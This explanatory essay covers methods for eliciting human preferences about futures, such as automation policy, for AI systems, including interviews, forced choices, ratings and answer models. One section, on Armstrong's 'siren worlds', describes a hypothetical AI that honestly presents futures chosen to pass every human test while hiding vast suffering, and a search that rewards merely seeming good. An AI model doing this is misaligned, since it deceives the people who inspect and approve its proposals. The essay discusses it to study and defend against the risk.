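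The life a respondent chooses could also change what she prefers. *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book, discusses his question of whether someone who prefers A to B would ever choose to become someone who prefers B. If a year of higher pay gave her expensive tastes and made her glad of her choice, her later approval would be partly a result of that choice. Quanta Magazine reports that Russell suggests machines learn which kinds of preference change people find acceptable. For respondents to judge this, the description of each life has to state how it might change the person living it, as well as how pleased she would be afterwards.

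One utopia in *Visualizing Utopia* makes the choice depend less on the forecast. Its citizens choose one of several worlds and a rule for reconsidering, such as returning to the starting room after ten years. In the automation case, the writer could add to each policy a public vote after five years. If the vote can reverse the policy, the respondent has to predict only whether she would like to try it.

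### When a search picks the futures

So far, the futures described have come from a short list. A system that instead searches for futures people will approve of creates another problem, even if everything it shows them is true. Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) explains why.

Armstrong's argument starts with an evil AI under tight constraints. It must design possible futures and present them honestly, and will then carry out whichever one people approve. It can do harm only through its choice of which futures to present. People test each future against their values, some summary measures and a limited number of follow-up questions, but any future is much more complicated than these tests. The AI can therefore design a future that passes every test but contains enormous suffering the tests don't detect. Armstrong calls such a future a *siren world*.

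He then takes the evil AI out of the story. The siren world is one of the possible futures whether or not anyone designs it, so a search through all of them for the one people like best could find it. The search could also find a *marketing world*, which contains no deliberately hidden evil but where all resources go into seeming good. People in a marketing world might keep announcing how happy they are in case someone is watching, which people in a truly good world don't do. If the inspectors add another test, the search will look for futures that pass that one as well.

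A simple model shows why the size of the search matters. Suppose the real worth of ordinary futures follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and people's errors in judging them follow the same curve but are independent of that worth. Suppose also that one future in a million is a siren world that looks better than all the ordinary ones. These numbers are invented.

| Futures searched | How good the best-looking ordinary future seems | How good it really is | Chance that the search includes a siren world |
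|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 63% |

Ordinary errors make the winner look twice as good as it is, but a wider search still finds a better future. Siren worlds reverse this. A search through ten futures will almost never find one, while a search through a million will probably find one and pick it. (A system that optimises a learned score can go wrong in the same way.)

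One commenter objected to Armstrong that the future that looks best by people's best criterion should still be their best bet, as it is in the middle columns. He replied that making a world seem good uses up resources that could have gone into improving it. Another commenter doubted that marketing worlds were plausible, because good things tend to come together. For example, a society with few abortions would probably also have less poverty and fewer unwanted pregnancies. Armstrong agreed that some worlds have all of these, but denied that the world with the *fewest* abortions would be one of them. It might have no pregnancies, or no people. The correlation holds among societies that people have seen, but a search for an extreme may lead to a world outside that range.

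Armstrong proposes searching less hard. People could choose at random among futures they find acceptable, or take the first acceptable one they find. They could also consider only the roughly 33 million futures that follow from 25 real yes-or-no decisions. At the invented rate in the table, these would include about 33 siren worlds, but Armstrong expects siren worlds to be much rarer among futures that follow from ordinary decisions. He adds the crucial condition that none of the decisions creates an AI that itself optimises for people's approval. A commenter pointed out that AI systems with slightly wrong goals may be more common than ones with the right goals, and could make siren-like futures common too, in which case choosing at random among acceptable futures would not help.

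Although the automation case has only three policies, the system could generate ten thousand variants of the shorter week, or ten thousand true descriptions of one variant, and show voters whichever tested best. Voters would then see only the facts that win approval, even if every sentence were accurate. The ministry therefore has to limit both the number of policies and the number of drafts.

A second party could also look for what the first left out. In a 2019 essay, Armstrong asked whether a future could be terrible in a way that nobody could explain to us. He thought a trustworthy adviser could always give at least a useful summary, because a future is bad only if it violates values that somehow derive from ours. The adviser could name the violated value and explain how it derives from what we care about now. One commenter was less sure, since he knows that some art is bad without being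 able to explain why. Armstrong's main worry was whether anyone could get such an adviser. He was very sceptical, and thought that doing so would probably mean having solved the whole problem of building a friendly AI. Debate between AI systems that are rewarded for exposing each other's omissions is an attempt to manage without a single trusted adviser.

Some checks don't require a full account of human values. Another commenter proposed looking for large amounts of suffering, which nearly everyone considers bad. Armstrong replied that such suffering might be impossible to find if a superintelligent system had deliberately hidden it. Reviewing the automation policies is easier, because the reviewer can ask who is worse off under each one and check the answer against tax records and hospital figures.

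### Learning from behaviour that has not happened

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) tested a small version of this process, in which a system learns from people's judgements of imagined events. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a simulator from recorded behaviour and uses it to invent new behaviour. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the system trains a reward model on the labels. The system repeats this until the user is satisfied, and only then acts.

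It generates four kinds of behaviour. Some are cases where several copies of the reward model disagree, so that a label is likely to teach it something. Others are the cases it rates highest, so that the user can catch mistakes that the system would otherwise exploit. It also shows the cases it rates lowest, to learn what is unsafe, and cases unlike any it has shown before. To create each one, it looks for the behaviour *τ* that maximises

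*J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*)

*J* measures how well the behaviour serves one of those purposes, *p* is the behaviour's probability under the simulator, and *λ* sets the weight given to realism. If *λ* is low, the system may query the user about behaviour that is informative but too strange to understand. If *λ* is high, the queries cover only familiar situations, where people with different values may agree.

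In a navigation task, the system had to reach a goal and avoid a trap it would rarely meet in training. Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and the final system never entered the trap. Systems that asked only about behaviour from the training environment failed 75% of the time. The navigation task needed unrealistic questions, while a car-racing game worked best with realistic ones. But the "users" were programs that labelled behaviour according to a known correct answer, so the experiments did not test whether people could judge what they saw.

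In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), human contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simple 3D world so that the system could learn a simulator. They spent another 10 hours judging simulated clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The system had to collect apples without, for example, falling off a cliff. In this task, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than training with a standard method, and the system collected two of the three apples on average. Most of the human work went into making the clips realistic rather than judging them.

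ReQueST users have to wait while it computes each new batch of clips. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) instead let a person play in the simulator for a few minutes, then asked for preferences between pairs of clips from that session. This took significantly less computation. Users could also give a safety reason for each preference, for instance that one car had driven onto the grass. These reasons could make the final system safer, though it sometimes performed worse as a result.

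None of this helps if the imagined future is wrong. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared imagined and real outcomes for robots handling objects, with a trained model as the judge instead of a person. When the judge saw only the starting image, the instruction and the planned movements, it picked the best of five options 30% of the time. Imagined videos of the results raised this to 33%, and recordings of the real results raised it to 51%. Kong and colleagues then trained an auditor to spot cases that the judge was likely to overrate. Rejecting those cases raised the success rate of the robots they trained by about 1.5 percentage points. The auditor learned from thousands of real outcomes paired with imagined ones. Nobody has such pairs for a country decades after automation, so an auditor for those futures would have to rely on nearer and smaller cases, such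 as towns that lost an industry or firms that tried a four-day week.

### Writing two futures for the automation case

The writer can begin with what the decision changes and keep everything else the same. Suppose machines raise what each hour of work produces by 25%. People could work four days for their present pay, or five days for 25% more. Both descriptions are set ten years from now, with the same prices and the same owners of the machines, and follow the same fictional nurse. They should be about equally long, use the same headings, and each include at least one drawback. Neither should use words such as "thriving", which show the writer's verdict.

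| | Shorter week | Higher incomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Work and pay** | The nurse works four days for the pay she now gets for five | She works five days for 25% more than she gets now |
| **An ordinary Friday** | She is at home; her children are at school until three | She is at work; her mother collects the children |
| **Public services** | The hospital has hired more nurses, but people wait two weeks longer for routine surgery | Waiting times are the same as today |
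| **A bad month** | The boiler breaks and she has no savings to replace it | Her mother falls ill and she can't get time off |
| **Changing course** | Parliament can restore the five-day week, but hospitals need a year to rearrange shifts | Parliament can shorten the week, but families with bigger mortgages would struggle |

The writer should mark which entries are assumptions and which are forecasts, and give a range for each forecast. If experts expect waits to grow by zero to eight weeks, writing "two weeks" hides a disagreement that could change which future people choose. To keep the description from becoming marketing, the writer should also fix the number of drafts in advance and never choose between them based on approval.

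To check for omissions, the writer asks about twenty people to read both futures, choose one, and describe what they pictured, including anything the table didn't mention. Suppose seven of them assumed that the nurse's husband still had a job, and five assumed that a machine had replaced him. The writer then asks everyone whether their choice would change if the other assumption were true. If several say yes, the writer should add a row about his job or write two versions of each future. If nobody would change their choice, the writer can leave his job out.

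This test catches only the gaps that readers notice. To find others, the writer gives the underlying forecasts to two outsiders, one who opposes the shorter week and one who opposes higher incomes. Each picks the fact that supporters of the option they oppose would least like to see in the table, and the writer adds it if it is accurate. People who already work four days a week can check the description of an ordinary Friday. The writer then repeats the test with a new group of readers and keeps revising until a group cannot name a missing fact that would change their choice.

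## Choosing the form of the questions

After a respondent reads the two descriptions of the nurse's life, the questioner could ask her to pick one future, rate both, or judge a harder case that he invents. He could also ask her to say in her own words what she hopes for, and then ask why. Each form takes a different amount of time and effort, and each leaves something out. The same person may also seem to want different things depending on the form, so whoever chooses the form partly decides what the system will learn.

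### Forced choices and the missing option

The question *Would you rather work four days for your present pay, or five days for 25% more?* is a *forced choice*, because the respondent has to pick one of the options. She can answer in seconds without writing anything, and a reward model can learn from thousands of such answers. A single answer shows which option she prefers but not by how much. To find that out, the questioner has to vary the terms. If she still picks the shorter week when the pay rise is 30%, but takes the money at 40%, the extra day off is worth between 30% and 40% of her present pay to her.

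It is worse if the answer a respondent wants isn't offered at all. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website that showed people a self-driving car about to kill one of two groups and had them decide which. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published an analysis of about 40 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. People tended to favour women over men, the rich over the poor and the young over the old. Age made one of the largest differences. The probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for the young than for the old, so the young survived in about three out of four cases where the groups differed in age.

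Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* points out that users had no way to say the car should treat both groups equally. When Bigman and Gray (2020) offered equal treatment as an answer in several studies, reported in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, most people wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray concluded that the apparent preference for inequality came from the question format.

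Suppose, for example, that out of 100 people, 70 want the car to ignore age, 22 want it to save the young and 8 want it to save the old. If the site makes everyone choose, the 70 have to press one of two buttons when they want neither. Perhaps 52 of them press "young", because a child has more years to lose, and 18 press "old". The site then records 74 votes for the young and 26 for the old. An engineer who follows these results would build a car that favours the young, although 70 of the 100 people wanted it to ignore age.

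The Moral Machine's researchers replied that Bigman and Gray had made equality sound too attractive. Few people like to reject an option with "equally" in its name. Bigman and Gray's second study used less flattering wording, and the share of people who chose equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. So the size of the preference for equality also depends on the format. But the Moral Machine's original questions still couldn't measure that preference, because they didn't offer equality as an answer.

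"Equal treatment" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the car picks a group at random, never swerves, or saves the larger group whoever is in it. The choice among these rules affects who dies. A respondent who picks "equal" has rejected a preference for the young, but the engineer still doesn't know which of these rules to implement.

A system trained on the original answers could also conflict with rules that people have adopted after more thought. In 2017, a German ethics commission recommended that self-driving cars not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or gender. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* notes that the Moral Machine results clash with this rule. It adds that the site's users knew exactly who would die, whereas a real car often would not know this.

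In the automation case, a respondent may decline to choose between the shorter week and the higher income because she likes them equally, dislikes both, wants each worker to choose, or first needs to know what happens to hospitals. A single "no preference" button would merge these answers, so the questioner should list them separately. But people can use the extra buttons to avoid a hard choice. If parliament has only two bills in front of it, the questioner can let her reject both and then ask which she would take if she had to. The second answer helps in choosing between the bills, but nobody should store it as her ideal.

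### Ratings

Ratings measure how much a respondent likes each future, rather than which one she prefers. She might score each from 1 to 6, and her scores could show that she finds both acceptable, or that she hates one and merely dislikes the other.

People also use ratings to describe their values in general. One standard questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, measures 19 values with three short statements each, 57 in all. Each statement describes something that is important to a person, such as being wealthy. Respondents rate how much each one resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) gave the questionnaire to 20 people and allowed about 20 minutes for it.

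Different people mean different things by the same number. A Korean participant thought that Koreans tend to pick something in the middle, and said that she might answer more strongly if she did it again. The usual correction is to subtract a person's average rating from each of her scores:

adjusted score = score for one value − the person's average over all statements

Suppose one respondent rates free time 6, income 5 and equality 4, and another rates them 4, 3 and 2. Subtracting each respondent's average, 5 for the first and 3 for the second, leaves both with +1, 0 and −1, so the correction treats them as having the same priorities. But if the first respondent really does care more about all three, the correction loses that information.

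The wording of the questions matters as much as the numerical ratings. One participant struggled with a statement about wanting her country to be "secure and stable" because she wondered whether agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Another realised afterwards that she had misread some questions. Ratings also don't force respondents to choose between things they value, so someone can give 6 to both free time and income without saying which she would give up.

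### Letting a language model write the questions

Ratings and forced choices normally come from a list that somebody wrote in advance. A language model can write new questions during a conversation and base each one on the answers so far. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this *generative active task elicitation* and tested it with GPT-4. They wanted questions that take little effort to answer and let a model predict the respondent's judgements accurately, so they combined the two aims into one quantity to minimise:

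*α* × *C*(*s*) + *β* × *A*(*f*, *f̂*)

Here *s* is everything the respondent has said, and *C* is the effort this took her, measured for example in words typed. Her actual judgements are *f*, the model's predictions of them are *f̂*, and *A* is the average gap between the two. The weights *α* and *β* set how much accuracy is worth an extra minute of her time. In the experiments, Li and colleagues fixed the time at five minutes and compared how well the methods predicted people's judgements.

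They gave GPT-4 one of three policies for what to ask:

- **Invented cases.** GPT-4 makes up a specific example and the respondent judges it.
- **Yes-or-no questions.** These can be more general, such as whether she enjoys articles about health.
- **Open questions.** She answers in her own words, for instance about her hobbies and why she likes them.

The three policies produced different information about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In the open version, GPT-4 asked how hunger and poverty affect the question. A participant replied that stealing is wrong but that stealing bread to survive is not immoral, which gives a principle without its limits. In the yes-or-no version, a participant began to mark those limits by approving of stealing to feed a starving child, but not when the thief could afford the bread and the shop was closed. In the invented case, a thief takes bread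 from a large corporation to feed his family. A participant said he probably wouldn't mind that but added, without being asked about motive, that he would object if the thief wanted to get back at the corporation.

After the five minutes, participants judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each conversation and gave a probability that the participant would say yes to each case. If it gave 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when the participant said no. Li and colleagues also checked the predictions after every minute, so that a method got credit for learning early.

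They recruited 388 participants across three topics: which articles to read, the bread question, and which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted instead of answering questions. In the article task, others labelled existing articles.

For articles and bread, all three policies predicted people's judgements significantly better than GPT-4 could without asking anything. Open questions did especially well for articles, clearly beating labelling. For bread, the yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraphs, but there were too few participants to be confident of the difference. For email addresses, only the invented cases were significantly better than not asking.

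The written paragraphs about email addresses made predictions slightly worse. This may have been chance, but some people had described rules they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". He could recognise an acceptable address more reliably than he could define one. People asked to write criteria for a good answer will probably have the same problem.

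Participants found yes-or-no questions and invented cases less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph. Those who talked to GPT-4 judged the test cases much as the paragraph writers did, so the conversation did not visibly change what they wanted. This is reassuring for a five-minute conversation about bread, but it is little evidence that an hour-long conversation about the future of work would also leave people's views unchanged.

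Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. GPT-4 imitated people well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral question, which is the closest of the three to a question about a good future.

The ranking of the policies is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger models may write better open questions and learn more from the replies. The test also favored some formats over others, because every test case had a yes-or-no answer. An open reply that explained *why* someone reads political news counted only if it helped predict her next yes or no. The objective is still relevant, because any questioner has to weigh a respondent's time against what can be learned from her answers. GPT-4 chose its questions by following a prompt, but a system can also calculate which question it would learn the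 most from.

### Asking what people want, and then why

Open questions used to be expensive because a person had to ask them and read the replies. Anthropic built a version of its AI model Claude that conducts interviews. Researchers set the goals, Claude drafts a plan, and the researchers edit it. Claude then asks everyone the same main questions but makes up follow-ups as it goes. In the interviewer's first test, Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI at work for 10 to 15 minutes each. Nearly all said afterwards that the conversation had captured their thoughts well.

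In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude's users to talk about what they want from AI. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives the central question as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" With this wording, people can set aside practical limits and describe more than what they think AI can do now.

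The interviewer then asked people what they hoped their wish would make possible. Many who had begun with productivity now talked about life outside work. Someone who wanted AI to automate emails turned out to want more time with family. A worker in Colombia said being more efficient had let her cook with her mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

A system that stored only the first answer would build a better email tool. If it stored the second, it could look for other ways to free her evenings, and in the automation case it might suggest the shorter week. The email tool might defeat her purpose, since her employer could fill the time it saves with more work. Several interviewees complained of this, including a freelance engineer in France who said he had to run faster just to stay in place.

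The second answer may not be the truer one, however. People know that wanting time with family sounds better than wanting to get ahead, so they may say they want it when asked about their deeper hopes. A questioner can test this by asking the person to choose between the two: *Suppose the email tool saved you an hour a day, and you could leave early or take on a project that might get you promoted. Which would you do?* If she chooses the project, her first answer may have been the better guide to what she wants.

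Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories. About 1% of people did not express a wish.

| What people most wanted | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine tasks to concentrate on harder or more meaningful work |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Growth, health or emotional support |
| Life management | 13.5% | Help with schedules, planning and mental load |
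| Time freedom | 11.1% | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income, security or an escape from money worries |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Progress on disease, poverty, climate or inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Gaining skills and knowledge |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making art, games, music, films or books |

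Each person got only one label, so someone who wanted money in order to work less could be counted in either the 11.1% for the shorter week or the 9.7% for higher incomes. These figures therefore can't be read as a vote on the automation case. Many people in the life-management row also wanted relief from chores. Some other interview methods keep more of each person's reasoning by turning the conversation into a short statement of what the person values, which others can read and judge.

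The wording of the question also affects the table. In a transcript that one participant posted online, *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*, Claude first asks what he last used a chatbot for, then what he would choose if AI could help him with anything "in your life". After those two questions, a person is likely to think of his own chores before poverty or climate change, so the low figure for societal transformation can't show that people care little about society.

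In a separate Anthropic survey, 51,993 Americans chose three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing disease. In the interviews, societal transformation, a category that includes medicine, reached only 9.4%. The two groups were different, and three choices produce higher figures than one main wish, but part of the gap probably comes from the list. Few people think of curing disease when asked what AI could do in their lives, but many pick it when they see it. The list may remind them of something they care about deeply, or it may offer an easy answer that sounds generous. An open question has the opposite weakness, since people leave out whatever does not come to mind.

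The interviews also reached only existing Claude users who accepted an invitation, so participants had already found AI useful enough to keep using it. People who avoid AI, including some who lost their jobs to it, had little chance of being interviewed. A sample of 80,000 doesn't fix this, because inviting more users only makes the estimate of users' views more precise.

Claude asked people about their hopes first, then whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have led people to dwell on the positive and to describe fears as the reverse of their hopes. For instance, those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic argues that the order should have affected each pair of hope and related fear about equally, but the overlap varied from 1.6 to 3 times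 the rate expected by chance. This is some evidence that the overlap is real, though it doesn't show that people would have named the same hopes if Claude had asked about fears first.

The percentages for hopes and fears are not comparable either, because each person could have only one main hope but any number of fears. People named 2.3 fears on average, most often unreliable AI (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%). Fear about jobs therefore has a higher percentage than any single hope, but this doesn't mean that more people feel it strongly.

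Claude conducted the interviews, sorted the answers and picked out quotations. If it misunderstands a kind of answer, the same mistake can pass through all three stages unless people check a sample by hand. The problem is worse when researchers use the interviews for questions that Claude didn't ask. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) inferred occupations, career stages and productivity gains from passing remarks. It could identify a career stage for only about half of the participants, and 42% gave no clear sign of whether AI had made them more productive. It warns that these inferences could be wrong and says researchers should confirm them with direct questions.

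People may also describe their own behaviour inaccurately. In the test with professionals, 65% said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said that it mainly did tasks for them. Records of how people use Claude showed a nearly even split, at 47% and 49%. The records came from other users, so the groups may differ, but Anthropic also suggests that people may have described how they would like to work. If so, their answers are worse evidence of behaviour but perhaps better evidence of what they value.

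### Inferring values from ordinary conversation

People already tell chatbots about their jobs, families and worries, so a system might learn what they value without asking. Yun and colleagues tested this with the same 20 people who filled in the 57-statement questionnaire. Over about a month, each person chatted with a bot called Day, which had instructions to act like a curious friend and did not ask about values. They sent it 159 messages on average, about topics such as lunch, gaming and stress at work. A language model then used the messages to predict each person's answers to the questionnaire.

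The model's answers matched the person's own exactly 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. On a six-point scale, random guesses would match exactly 17% of the time and be within one point at most half the time, so the model had learned something, but not much. It did best on values such as achievement and humility. It did badly on wealth, which is a problem for the automation case. It once inferred that a man did not care about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

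Participants then compared two charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart from their own answers, and five preferred the model's. One of those five had misread some statements that the model had interpreted correctly. Another participant thought the model's chart reflected a wish to be rich that he preferred not to admit. Conversation can reveal things that people would play down in a questionnaire.

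The most worrying mistakes involved values that people hadn't mentioned. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. The model's fluent explanation made the mistake worse, because he began to agree with it when he read it, saying that he just didn't think about the subject. But people rarely chat about things they can take for granted. A respondent who has always had a hospital nearby may never mention it, and would still be horrified by a future without one. A system that treats silence as indifference will miss the values that Jaan Tallinn called too obvious to mention.

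Yun and colleagues also had language models answer questions on each person's behalf. One model used a month of the person's casual chats, and another used only their scores from a 20-minute questionnaire. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6. On personal questions they had written themselves, such as what love means to them, the answers based on chats scored slightly higher, at 4.83 against 4.62. On wealth and what the rich owe society, which is the closest question to how a country should share the gains from automation, the scores were almost the same, at 4.80 for the chats and 4.85 for the questionnaire. The comparison is only suggestive, because the participants were a small group of people in their twenties and the ratings mixed what an answer said with how it sounded.

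Listening costs respondents almost no effort, but they give up privacy. Seventeen of the 20 worried about companies using such methods to build profiles of people's values. Chats also contain information about relatives and flatmates who never agreed to take part. If people do agree, a system could use their conversations to decide what to ask about and then let them answer. For the man above, it would ask: *You've never mentioned national security. Is that because it doesn't matter to you, or because you've never had to worry about it?*

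### The automation case in each form

The sample questions below all concern the same choice. The costs are rough estimates for one respondent who has already read the two futures.

| Form | Sample question | Cost | What the answer reveals | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Would you rather have a four-day week at your present pay, or a five-day week for 25% more? | Seconds | Which of the two she prefers | A wish for something else, and how strongly she feels |
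| Choice with ways out | The same question, with "either", "neither", "let each worker choose" and "I need to know more" | Seconds | Whether the two options fit what she wants | What she would pick if she had to |
| Rating | How acceptable is each future, from 1 to 6? | Seconds for each | Whether she could live with both | What she would give up for one of them |
| Yes-or-no question | Should people who can't work get the same share of the gains as people who can? | Seconds | Where she stands on one principle | Exceptions and reasons |
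| Invented case | Your week gets shorter, but your free day is Tuesday, when your children are at school. Do you still want it? | A minute | A condition she hadn't mentioned | How she would judge more ordinary cases |
| Open question | If machines did a fifth of your work, what would you want to happen? | Several minutes | Options the questioner hadn't thought of | Whatever doesn't come to mind |
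| Follow-up "why" | What would that make possible for you? | A minute or two | The reason behind the wish | Reasons she doesn't like to admit |
| Conversation without questions | None: the system reads what she has already told a chatbot about her week | No extra time | Concerns she wouldn't think to report | Anything she has never had a reason to mention |

The questioner should ask the respondent the open question before showing her any list, because the options on a list will influence what she says. The closed questions then make her answers comparable with other people's.

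Suppose she answers the open question by saying that she wants more money. The interviewer asks what it would make possible, and she says that she could give up her Saturday shift and watch her daughter play football, which suggests that the shorter week would suit her better than the pay rise. But when the interviewer describes the free Tuesday, she says that she would rather take the money. She wants to be free when her children are, and neither policy promises that. In a forced choice, she would have picked one of the two, and the system would have recorded a preference for shorter weeks or for higher incomes. Now the interviewer can add a third option, such as five shorter days that end when school does, and ask other respondents about it.

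## Interpreting answers that are noisy, unstable or biased

Suppose a respondent is asked on ten different days to choose between a shorter working week and a higher income, and she picks the shorter week eight times. She may prefer the shorter week and have made a mistake twice. She may also have changed her mind, or never have had a settled view. A system's conclusion depends on its answer model.

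### The standard answer model

The usual model assumes that people tend to pick the option they value more, and that they slip more often when the options are close:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* × gap))

The gap is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. *b* measures how reliably the respondent picks the option with the higher utility. If the gap is zero, she picks A half the time. With *b* = 1, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of A and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A larger *b* moves both percentages closer to 100%. If *b* = 0, she picks A half the time whatever the gap.

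To predict answers to new questions, the system can calculate the gap from features of the options. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) does this for choices between two kidney patients. It multiplies each difference between the patients, such as how many more years one has waited, by a weight for how much the respondent cares about it, and adds up the results. In the automation case, the features would be free days and pay, and the system would estimate the two weights from many choices with different amounts of each.

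The respondent above picked the shorter week 80% of the time. The model gives that figure only when *b* × gap is 1.39, and many combinations of *b* and gap have that product.

| *b* | Gap | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | She values the shorter week more and follows her values fairly reliably |
| 4 | 0.35 | She values it slightly more and follows her values very reliably |
| −1 | −1.39 | She values the higher income more and tends to pick what she values less |

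In the first two rows she values the same policy more, and in the third she values the other one more. In the opening example, which used invented probabilities, one answer in favour of the shorter week raised the chance that free time mattered most to her from 0.40 to 0.72. If the system assumed instead that she answers backwards, the same answer would lower that chance to 0.08, and the system would recommend higher incomes.

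### Why behaviour can't settle it

The third row looks perverse, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that no amount of evidence about a person's behaviour can rule it out. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. Even if an observer already knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function still fits, because for each one there is some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour. Watching her for longer therefore can't help.

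Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does little to show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. An observer can take any sensible explanation and put a minus sign in front of both, so that the person wants the opposite of what she seemed to want and pursues it as badly as possible. The new explanation fits the same behaviour, and the two minus signs barely lengthen the program.

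Some absurd explanations are even among the shortest. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that whatever she does is exactly what she wants, so the man who works fifty hours a week wants all fifty hours, even the ones he wastes. A sensible explanation has to record which biases he has and how strong each one is, which takes a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it, and their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language.

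They illustrate what could help with the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. These motives are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see that she was calculating from the cards, and who knew what each step of her reasoning stood for, could tell which motive she had. Asking for reasons is a crude way of getting at those steps.

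Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for what a learner has to assume about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational. The mildest is that *b* is positive. A questioner can check this with a question that has an obvious answer. Boerstler and colleagues included pairs in which a transplant would *shorten* one patient's life, and discarded the session if a participant got one wrong. This check works only on the assumption that nobody paying attention would want to waste a kidney, which hardly anyone would dispute but which did not come from the data.

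With a positive *b*, the model still treats every mistake as a random slip, so it interprets a mistake that someone makes every time as a preference. Suppose a man plans each morning to leave work at five but stays until seven. A model that allows only for random slips infers that he wants to stay. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, built models that allow for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the bias and the preference together. Such a model could infer that he wants to go home but gives in each time to the urge to answer another email. But it can find only the biases that its designers included, and a wrong model of what someone wants can lead to disastrous decisions made with great confidence.

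People often judge what someone else really wants. They say, for example, that a friend doesn't really want another drink, and other friends agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take that agreement as evidence that people share assumptions they never learned from observation, and hope that researchers can find a minimal set of them. They also note that such judgements vary between cultures, and that people assess even their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. So designers can't copy the assumptions from one group and expect everyone to accept them.

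### What asking again can show

To measure slips, the questioner can ask the same question in a second session. Suppose a respondent gives the answer that matches her values with probability *r* each time, and a slip in one session makes a slip in the next no more likely. Her two answers agree if both match her values or neither does:

agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

If *r* is 0.9, agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. So a questioner who finds 82% agreement can infer that each answer is about 90% reliable. In the answer model, *b* × gap is then about 2.2.

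But an *r* of 0.1 also gives 82%. A respondent who picked against her values nine times in ten would repeat her answers as often as one who followed them nine times in ten, so retesting can't rule out the reversed values either.

A retest also misses any bias that is present both times. Suppose 30 out of 100 respondents prefer the higher income, but they pick the shorter week in both sessions because the question calls it "more time for your family". Their answers match, so the retest shows no error. Knowing that the answers will train an AI can have a similar effect. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people adjusted their answers for this reason, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach the system a norm. Designers may even want this if they are trying to learn the norm rather than the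 person's own habits, but repeating the question won't show them which of the two the answers reflect.

The formula can also give wrong results when answers are not independent. If the respondent remembers what she said last week and repeats it, the formula overstates her reliability. If she has since changed her mind for a good reason, the formula counts the change as an error.

### The same dilemmas, ten times over

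Boerstler and colleagues measured how much people's moral choices vary when nothing relevant changes. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. There were up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 such pairs. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis included 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, after excluding those who answered fewer than half of the questions.

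In one hard case from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependant and has waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited three. B could also work more hours afterwards but is obese, while A is underweight. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

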